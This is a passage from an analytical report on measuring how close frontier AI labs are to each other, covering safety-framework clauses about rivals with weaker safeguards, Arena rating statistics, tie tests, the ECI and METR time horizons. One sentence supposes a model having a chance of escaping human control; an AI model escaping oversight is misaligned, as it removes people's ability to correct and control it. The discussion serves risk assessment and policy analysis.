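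Anthropic delayed a release even though a rival was level with it at the time. On 30 November, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six more weeks, and for longer if its safety work was not good enough by January. He explained that the systems for detecting misuse were not yet up to the standard that more capable models need. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of the model. Anyone relying on the lead clause to predict when Anthropic would be cautious would probably have missed this.

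### Clauses about rivals with weaker safeguards

Other companies' clauses are closer to Anthropic's old exception than to Appendix A. Williams and colleagues looked at the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 and found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

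OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies when another developer has a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the dangerous fields OpenAI tracks, and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that field, but only if it can rigorously confirm this and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

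Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows it to adjust its recommended security levels if, for example, a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it later removed that line.

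Both companies treat a rival as close only if it has already reached the same dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's clause, a competitor that hasn't reached "High" capability in cybersecurity doesn't count, whether it is one month away or nine. A competitor that has reached it counts even if it is far behind in everything else. An overall ECI gap is therefore a poor guide to whether OpenAI may relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind's example also refers to public models, so a rival's secret model wouldn't count.

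Meta's clause affects whether a model counts as dangerous in the first place. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without that model. If a competitor's model would enable the scenario equally well, Meta's could fall below the threshold without getting any safer. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

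### The case for these clauses, and the difficulty of checking them

Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning in any detail. Anthropic argued in 2025 that if another developer had already created the danger, the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be small. OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitively reasonable, since a company might well ask why it should pay for protections that don't make the world appreciably safer. They add that strict safeguards can be a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks gives that as a reason.

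Their objection is that a company would have to establish three facts, each of which is hard to confirm. One is that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model required them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

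The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Labs keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's behavior doesn't necessarily reveal what its developer did before release. Two labs can also get equally good protection from different techniques.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. For misuse, this requires that criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may do more harm in combination. The risk of accidents depends on how many people use a model, so a second poorly protected model exposes more people. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the risk.

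OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival answers part of this. If every company kept that promise and could measure safeguards accurately, none would fall below the least careful one. But measurement errors could still drive safeguards down. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, with lab A at 10 and lab B at 8. Each lab underestimates the other's level by two points and is willing to drop to one point above what it sees. A thinks B is at 6 and drops to 7. B then thinks A is at 5 and drops to 6, so A drops to 5. The decline continues even though each lab believes at every step that it is the more careful one. With accurate measurements, A would have dropped to 9 and B would have stayed at 8.

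GovAI published its critique before Anthropic rewrote its policy, but the first difficulty also applies to Appendix A. A lab that overestimated its rivals could have wrongly lowered its safeguards under the old exception. Under the new clause, the same mistake would make it conclude that it has no lead and does not have to delay.

### What Anthropic's risk reports compare

Anthropic's policy provides for a published comparison with rivals, called a competitive landscape analysis. It would cover how the company's current and future capabilities and its safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic has to include the analysis in a risk report only if it judges that systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution to that risk is small.

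That hasn't happened so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated all four of the risks it covered as low or very low, and its table of contents lists no competitive landscape analysis. Two of the ratings rose in August, but neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The comparison with rivals therefore depends on a rating that Anthropic gives itself. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

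The reports do compare Anthropic with its rivals on risk. For each danger, the February report considers the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August post, the blogger thezvi welcomed the use of both measures. Neither gives the distance between labs in points or months, so they can't be used to date a parity period. A lab nine months ahead with excellent safeguards could add much less risk than a lab slightly behind.

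The August report did disclose one fact about capability that a rival could use, which was that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A competitor that had been measuring its distance from Mythos 5 now knew it was further behind than it had thought, unless it had an unreleased model of its own.

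## Gaps in leaderboard ratings

Arena publishes ratings for nearly every major model and updates them as votes come in, so it is the easiest place to find a level gap in points. The way Arena turns votes into ratings determines what a point means and what the smallest meaningful gap is.

### From votes to ratings

Arena first used the standard Elo system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. That is reasonable for a chess player who is improving, but a model normally stays the same from one vote to the next. Arena later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates ratings from all the votes together (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025).

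*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) sets out the formula. Every model has a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has 2, A should win 60% of votes. Ratings are logarithms of these strengths, and by the usual Elo convention a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. So if A's rating minus B's is *d*,

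A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64% and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

The strengths come from a logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded votes most likely. *VisionArena* (2024), which applies the method to questions about images, turns each vote into a row of numbers, with 1 for the model that appeared first, −1 for the one that appeared second and 0 for every other model. It also records whether the first model won.

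Suppose the invented lab Alder beats Birch in 60 votes out of 100, and Birch beats a third lab, Cedar, in 60 out of 100. Each result implies a rating gap of 70 points. Nobody has compared Alder with Cedar, but the rating method adds the two gaps and predicts that Alder would win 69% of the time. As Singh and colleagues point out, this works only if chains of votes connect all the models and the votes are a fair sample. The method also gives each model only one rating. If one lab is 100 points ahead of another in coding and 100 behind in writing, and users ask about each equally often, the two will look level overall despite the 100-point gap in each subject.

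The basic formula allows only wins and losses, so ties have to be converted. *SciArena* (2025), which follows Chatbot Arena's method, counts half of the tied votes as wins for one model and half as wins for the other. Ties made up more than a third of Chatbot Arena's earlier data, so a model's win rate under this method can be much higher than the share of votes it wins outright. If 36 votes in 100 are ties, a model with an expected win rate of 53% wins about 35 votes outright and loses 29.

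### The gaps in March 2026

The formula makes it possible to say what the ratings in Stanford's AI Index meant to somebody comparing answers:

| Company | Best rating, March 2026 | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
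| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |

Only the first four were within 25 points of each other, and Alibaba was more than twice as far behind the leader as OpenAI was. Stanford HAI places all six in the "top tier" in the same passage, so readers could easily think all six were within 25 points.

OpenAI's answer would have won about 47% of votes against Anthropic's, so a user would have had trouble noticing the gap. But in early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win about 76% of votes between the two.

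### Why a percentage gap has no fixed meaning

Stanford HAI also states some gaps as percentages. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points (1,503 to 1,464), which the Index gives as 2.7% (39 divided by 1,464).

The rating of 1,464 is arbitrary. Votes determine only the differences between ratings, so Arena could add any constant to every rating without changing its predictions. If it subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the percentage gap would be 39 divided by 464, or 8.4%, and if it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%. The American model would win about 56% of votes in every case.

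Different calculations produce ratings with different zero points, so the ratings can't be compared directly. A sample run in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124, while the Index gives Google's best model of early 2023 a rating of 1,117. The seven-point difference does not measure Google's progress over those two years.

The choice of which rating to divide by can slightly change the published percentage. The Index gives the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open one as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower gives 3.4%.

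The same gap in points also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise. In late November 2026 the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 39 points again, but both models had higher ratings, so the gap was 2.6% by the same calculation. A chart of percentages would show the two countries getting closer even though the expected share of votes had not changed.

### The standings in late November 2026

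The Chinese technology site ITHome reprints Arena's tables every week. ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for 23 to 29 November has these ratings on the general text leaderboard:

| Company | Best-rated model | Rating | Votes | Points behind Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 20 |
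| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 1,488 ± 4 | 45,111 | 39 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,484 ± 4 | 41,147 | 43 |

Meta had been 168 points behind Anthropic in March and was now five points ahead. OpenAI and xAI had no model in the top ten, so neither had a rating above 1,501. OpenAI was therefore at least 26 points behind Google on Arena at about the time it shared first place with Anthropic on the ECI. A lack of recent OpenAI models on Arena doesn't fully explain this gap, because GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard on 11 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

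Arena's separate leaderboard for building websites ranked the models in a different order. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,822, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,769 and GPT-6 Astra had 1,764. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 58 points, enough to win about 58% of votes between the two. On a third leaderboard, which measures how well models carry out longer tasks as agents, Claude Fable 5.2 was more than eight percentage points ahead of the next model, also Anthropic's. So Arena's data from the same week support both a close race behind Google and clear leads for Anthropic in web development and agents.

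### Testing for a tie

The number after each ± sign gives a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the model's true rating. LMArena's sample code uses 95% intervals, which should contain the true rating about 95 times in 100 if the statistical assumptions hold. Arena used to calculate the intervals by resampling, which meant drawing votes at random from the real ones, with repeats, and recomputing the ratings many times to see how much they moved. It replaced this with a formula in July 2025. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already found in simulations that a formula and resampling gave nearly identical intervals.

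More votes make the intervals narrower, but halving an interval takes about four times as many votes. Claude Fable 5 had an interval of ±6 with 17,799 votes at the start of August and ±4 with 45,277 votes in late November.

Two models are in a statistical tie if the gap between them is too small to tell from zero. The standard test puts an interval around the gap itself. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, its half-width is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two ± figures. For Meta and Anthropic that is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5. The gap is 5, so they are tied. Separating them at that distance would take roughly 50,000 votes for each model. (Errors from a single regression are not fully independent. Somebody with the raw votes could do better by resampling them and counting how often the order changes.)

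A common shortcut, calling two models tied if their intervals overlap, produces more ties than the standard test. Google and Meta are 15 points apart and the half-width for the gap is 11.7, so the standard test separates them. But Google's interval starts at 1,517 and Meta's ends at 1,518, so they are tied under the shortcut.

Arena's own rule is looser still. It counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The best rank in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena also gives each model a raw rank, which is based only on its rating and never allows ties.

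Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to fourth, because three other models have intervals that reach above 1,517. Claude Opus 5.5 could rank as high as third, because only two models have intervals entirely above its own. Both could rank third or fourth, so Arena's rule counts them as tied even though their intervals don't overlap. With the rounded figures ITHome printed, all of the top ten models are tied with first place.

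| Pair | Gap | Test on the gap | Intervals overlap | Arena's rank spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | 15 | separate | tied | tied |
| Google and Anthropic | 20 | separate | separate | tied |
| Meta and Anthropic | 5 | tied | tied | tied |

A researcher who defined parity as a tie for first place could thus find one, two or three companies in first place on the same day, depending on the test. The test on the gap is the best of these for comparing two labs, because it directly measures whether one is ahead. Arena designed its rule to show how uncertain a model's rank is, and a cautious range is adequate for that purpose.

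Ratings of new models need extra care. ITHome reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the text leaderboard in early August with a rating of 1,496, 13 points behind the leader. Five weeks later its rating was 1,480, and it was 27 points behind. Anyone who had used the first table to date when Alibaba reached parity would have had to retract that date. Comparing each company's highest-rated model increases the risk of such errors, because a new model with few votes is more likely to be its company's highest-rated by luck.

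### A tie is not the same as a small gap

A tie can mean that two models are equally good, or that there are too few votes to tell. Google's two best models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, are seven points apart with a margin of error of about 11 points, so they could be level or Carbon could be about 18 points better.

With enough votes, a three-point gap would be distinguishable from zero, even though the better model would win only 50.4% of votes. It seems unlikely that any lab would change its testing schedule over so small a difference.

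A researcher can show that two labs are close by choosing the largest gap that still counts as close and checking that the whole interval for the measured gap is below it. If that limit is 25 points, which is a win rate of about 54%, Meta and Anthropic count as close because Meta's lead is between −3.5 and 13.5 points. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with 84,109 votes, is between about 11 and 23 points, so those two models also count as close, although they aren't tied. Google's lead over Anthropic's best model is between 8 and 32 points, so we can't tell from the votes whether the two companies were within 25 points.

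Measuring parity by ties instead of rating gaps would make labs look closer when there is less data, because less data widens the confidence intervals. The intervals also widened when Arena changed how it weighted votes in July 2025, and Arena warned that more models would tie. A parity period based on ties could have started that week even if no company had released anything.

### Have the gaps really narrowed?

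*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) is the most thorough study of Arena's history. It covers ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. Arena rates models separately in 28 categories, and the study uses the eight that were available throughout, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and hard prompts.

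Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's gap to the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. These percentages don't depend on the arbitrary constant, because it cancels out when one gap is compared with another.

The leaderboard ranks models, though, and one company can have many. In late November 2026 the ten best models came from three companies, and the tenth was Anthropic's. Raman and colleagues therefore also counted developers. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the number within 200 points rose to 1.4 times. Since a model 100 points ahead wins 64% of votes, these increases are good evidence that the field became more crowded. They are weak evidence about the gap between the top two labs, which is the gap that matters in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because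 that gap could have stayed the same while other developers moved closer to the leader.

Raman and colleagues then studied what happened when a developer's new model replaced its old one at the top of its range. They had 106 such replacements from 12 developers, and used only new models that had been out for at least 56 days, so that the ratings had time to settle. For each category, they compared how far the old model was behind the best rival with how much the new model improved on the old one.

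The catch-up coefficient was 0.48 (standard error 0.117), after allowing for each developer's usual progress in a category and for changes in the category that quarter. If a lab is 30 points behind in mathematics and 10 behind in writing, its next model should improve by about 9.6 points more in mathematics, other things being equal. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

Chance errors in the ratings could produce this result. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, the model looks further behind than it is, and its successor then seems to improve more. When Raman and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 individual votes in half at random and rated the same models on each half. Chance alone produced a slope of about 0.10, far too small to explain 0.48.

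The estimate of 0.48 changed in other checks but stayed positive. It was 0.46 for 2025 and 0.85 for 2026. Splitting the replacements into two groups gave 0.50 and 0.33. Comparing only categories within the same release raised it to 0.95. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but 0.48 is a poor basis for forecasting how fast a particular lab will catch up.

A further result counts against the idea that labs were reacting to each other. A gap can be large because the lab is weak or because its rival is strong, and Raman and colleagues separated the two. A stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (the coefficient was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116). Labs seem to improve most where they are weak, which could be because early improvements are easier. Raman and colleagues suggest these diminishing returns as one possible mechanism but say that their data can't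 show what caused the convergence.

Labs also kept some of their strengths and weaknesses. After removing each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, the study found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic was persistently weak in the English category, and Cohere was strong in creative writing. Google and Meta tended to do relatively well in creative writing and long conversations, and worse in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were better at following instructions and at long requests. The differences between categories grew at first, then shrank in later periods.

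This helps explain the November standings, in which Google and Meta led on general text and Anthropic led in web development. (The study covers usage of models as well, through data from the service OpenRouter.)

### Private testing and the taste of voters

Singh and colleagues raised the best-known objection to Arena's ratings in 2025, which was that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted their finding that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

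Some of the benefit of testing many versions is luck. If a company tested 27 equally good versions, each with an interval of ±10, the top scorer would on average score about 10 points above its true rating. That would have mattered little in 2023, when OpenAI led Google by 205 points, but it is twice the gap between Meta and Anthropic in November 2026.

Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had greatly overstated the effect. It also rejected their claim that a company could submit the same model twice and receive substantially different scores, saying that the scores were within a reasonable confidence interval and that the paper had left the intervals out. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has labelled the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

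The reply is convincing about luck, because new votes remove it if researchers leave out preliminary scores. But a lab still gains an advantage from finding the version voters like best. Arena regards that advantage as legitimate and argues that a good benchmark should help companies identify their best models. It is a problem for anyone measuring capability, because a lab that tests 27 versions may beat an equally capable lab that tests one.

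Voters may like things that have little to do with ability. Willison mentioned bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. *VisionArena* found that InternVL2 was the highest-rated open model on its leaderboard largely because of its style.

Arena tries to correct for style by adding features such as an answer's length to the regression, a method called style control. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, a gap of 70 points, but writes much longer answers. If length alone would win 55% of votes between equally good models, the regression assigns about 35 points to length and leaves a gap of 36. The AI Index used ratings with style control, so its figures already allow for this. But the method can correct only for features that someone has measured, and a friendly tone is harder to measure than length. In August 2025, Arena went back to ratings without style control for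 its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

### Changes of method and easy prompts

Arena has made several changes to what it counts. In May 2026 it began to include votes from ordinary chats with a single model. It had been turning 10% of these chats into comparisons since March. They had longer and harder prompts and more coding, but the votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added terms to the regression to correct for both biases, then gradually added older votes of this kind, and said that scores might shift slightly.

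Small shifts in ratings matter when the gaps between labs are small. A series that combines ratings published before and after a change in Arena's method could show two labs converging when only the calculation has changed. Subtracting ratings from the same day's table removes any shift that affects all ratings equally, but it doesn't correct for a change in the mix of prompts. For periods where Arena has released individual votes, the safest approach would be to recompute all the ratings from those votes with one method.

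The most important objection to using these ratings to date parity is that easy prompts can make the gap between models look small. If somebody asks for a birthday message, two frontier models will probably both write a good one, and the vote will depend on taste. Suppose 90% of prompts are like this and split evenly, while the better model wins 80% of votes on the other 10%. It then wins 53% of votes overall, a gap of 21 points, but the gap on the difficult prompts alone is 241 points. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI in March 2026 could therefore reflect either a trivial difference or a very large one.

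To try to address this, Arena's staff introduced Arena Expert in November 2025. It uses only the most specialised and demanding 5.5% of prompts, and they reported that it separated models more sharply. An earlier category for hard prompts included about a third of all prompts.

The November 2026 ratings suggest that the problem is serious at the top of the general leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February, had 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the ECI, had 1,502. On the web development leaderboard, where a user can see whether a page works, Fable 5.2 ranked first. It would be strange to conclude that Anthropic's models had hardly improved in nine months, though they may have made almost no progress at writing answers that people prefer.

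## Gaps in combined benchmark scores

Most benchmarks have right answers, so a friendly tone or a neat list doesn't raise a model's score on them, as it can in Arena's votes. But a single benchmark rarely separates the leading labs for more than a few years, so comparing 2023 with 2026 requires a scale that covers both. Researchers build one by combining many benchmarks, and they can then use the rate of progress on it to convert a gap in points into months.

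### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near zero, just as it can't distinguish between models that all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT.

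Gaps between models' scores start to shrink well before the models reach the maximum score. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, but leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models also solved the 30 omitted questions, the gap on all 70 would be about six points.

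When a benchmark gets too easy, testers replace it with a harder one, so gaps measured before and after the change aren't directly comparable. A lab that was 10 points behind on both the 2023 tests and the 2026 tests may have moved much closer to the leader or fallen much further behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the break is unavoidable because people design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and developers then improve on it until it no longer does. So they divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and use different benchmarks for each. This is sensible for comparing models within an era, but less useful for judging whether labs were closer in 2026 than in 2023, because the scores have no common unit across eras.

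### One scale from many benchmarks

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives every model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a steepness, *α*. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Arena's formula, but it compares a model with a benchmark instead of with another model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is steeper, and *α* is larger, when the tasks are closer in difficulty, because scores then rise quickly once models become good enough.

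Suppose Alder's best model has a capability of 2.6, Birch's has 2.4, and they take three benchmarks with a steepness of 2:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 0.7 points |
| 2.5 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10 points |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.7 points |

The gap in capability is 0.2 throughout. Anyone who saw only the first or last benchmark would think the labs were level.

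Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose one model scores 50% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, both with a steepness of 2. The new benchmark must be 1.1 units harder than the old one. If a later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 50%, it is 1.1 units more capable than the first model. The paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

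The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Arena's ratings, but here the size of a unit is arbitrary too. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0 and its steepness at 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models were 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

The ECI now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. It adjusts for lucky guesses, so that a score of 25% on a test with four options counts as zero. It also adjusts for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, for example, had an error rate of 43%. If a model has several settings, its best score on each benchmark counts. A model needs at least four benchmark scores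 to get an ECI score.

Epoch leaves out Elo-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. The ECI and Arena therefore rest on different evidence, so a finding that two labs are close is better supported when both show it.

### From points to months

The simplest way to convert a level gap into a time gap is to divide it by the frontier's slope, which is how fast the best score has been rising. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives 0.36 years, or a little over four months. The slope's 95% interval was 0.45 to 0.67, which makes the answer anything from three and a half to five months. (These were ten models, not ten labs, though they included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.)

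Because progress has sped up, a gap of the same number of points now corresponds to less time. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year for ordinary models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but by 14 a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024.

| Frontier's slope | Time equal to a gap of 3 ECI points |
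|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 6 months |
| 14 points a year | 2.6 months |

A lab that was three points behind in both 2023 and 2025 had therefore more than halved its distance in time.

It is unclear which slope to use between April and September 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. On that estimate, a three-point gap in June 2024 amounted to just over two months. On the other estimate, which starts the faster trend in September, the same gap amounted to six months. The 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so the data can't settle which slope is right.

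Dividing a gap by the frontier's slope also assumes that the lab behind will improve at the frontier's pace. In Epoch's scores, the resulting estimate was close in one case and far off in another. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Google's best model was 4.2 points behind, which is 3.6 months at 14 points a year. Google passed GPT-5 after 3.4 months. But in July 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4, or more than 13 months at 6 points a year, and Anthropic caught up in under eight months. Two cases are limited evidence, but the second error is large enough to move a lab across any reasonable threshold. The error was larger when there was one clear leader and everyone else was closing in.

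The slope may have changed again in 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range for the broader speed-up in capabilities as about 1.3 to 3 times.

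The later ECI scores fit with this. Epoch's trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, predicted a best score of 168.6 on 26 November, with a 90% range of 165.0 to 174.7. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 that week, near the top of the range. That implies a rise of roughly 25 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June, although this rate is uncertain because the two scores come from separate calculations. At this rate, Google's three-point deficit in October 2026 equals about six weeks of progress, rather than two and a half months at the old rate.

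### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a unit that means something by itself. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Horizons grow by doubling, so the useful comparison between two labs is a ratio. If one lab's best model has a horizon of 20 hours and another's has 10, they are one doubling apart, and the time gap is one doubling time. In general,

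time gap = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / trailing lab's horizon)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. A lab whose models could handle tasks half as long as the leader's was therefore about 3.6 months behind in November 2026. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. With its previous set of tasks, the estimate for the same period was 165 days, or 5.4 months. Changing the tasks therefore cut about a month from the apparent lead of any model that could handle tasks twice as long as its rival could.

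METR's horizons and the ECI are closely related. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a lab with a three-point lead could be expected to handle tasks about 50% longer. But the two measures aren't fully independent, because the ECI now includes METR's horizons as one of its benchmarks.

They can also disagree about who is close. Epoch's tables have both measures for the best models of four labs on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 had an ECI score of 150 and a horizon of 137 minutes. The conversions below use 14 ECI points a year and, because METR measured these horizons with its older tasks, a doubling time of 165 days:

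| Lab | ECI points behind GPT-5 | In months | Time horizon | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3.1 | 2.6 | 110 minutes | 1.7 |
| Google | 4.2 | 3.6 | 39 minutes | 9.9 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 4.8 | 114 minutes | 1.5 |

Anthropic was the furthest behind on the ECI but the closest on METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks that suited its models. Google was under four months behind on the ECI and nearly ten months behind on time horizons. The time horizon estimates are also very uncertain. GPT-5's could have been anywhere from 67 to 271 minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 19 to 70. Even so, a researcher with a six-month threshold would have counted Google as a close rival on the ECI but not on time horizons.

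Part of that uncertainty comes from the people METR timed, because METR uses the average time of those who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for small samples, failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

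If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the factor cancels out in the ratio between two labs' horizons. But an error that affects some models more than others would distort the comparison. For example, counting failed human attempts raised horizons by between 28% and 47%. If the leader's horizon rose by 47% and its rival's by 28%, the gap would grow by a fifth of a doubling, or about three weeks at the current rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

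Measured time horizons have a ceiling too. METR wrote in January that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. It has since added harder tasks, on which Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

### How long each lab stayed in front

Another way to use the ECI is to count how long each leader stayed in front, regardless of the size of the gap. Epoch AI did this in 2026 for every model that had the highest score when it was released. GPT-4 led the longest, at 352 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 98, its smaller model o1-mini at 96, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. The 17 models that led after GPT-4 stayed in front for a median of about seven weeks.

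It would be easy to conclude that the lead has been changing hands every seven weeks. It hasn't, because a model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one. When GPT-5 replaced o3-pro at the top, OpenAI overtook OpenAI. Counting by lab, with the scores Epoch used in September 2026, gives a different history:

| Lab in first place | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
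| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

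(One of Epoch's tables dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025 instead of 25 March, which would move six days from Google to OpenAI.)

OpenAI led for 1,014 of these 1,183 days (86%). The median spell in the lead lasted 12 weeks. OpenAI led without a break from 16 April to 18 November 2025. Epoch's count by model splits that period among o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

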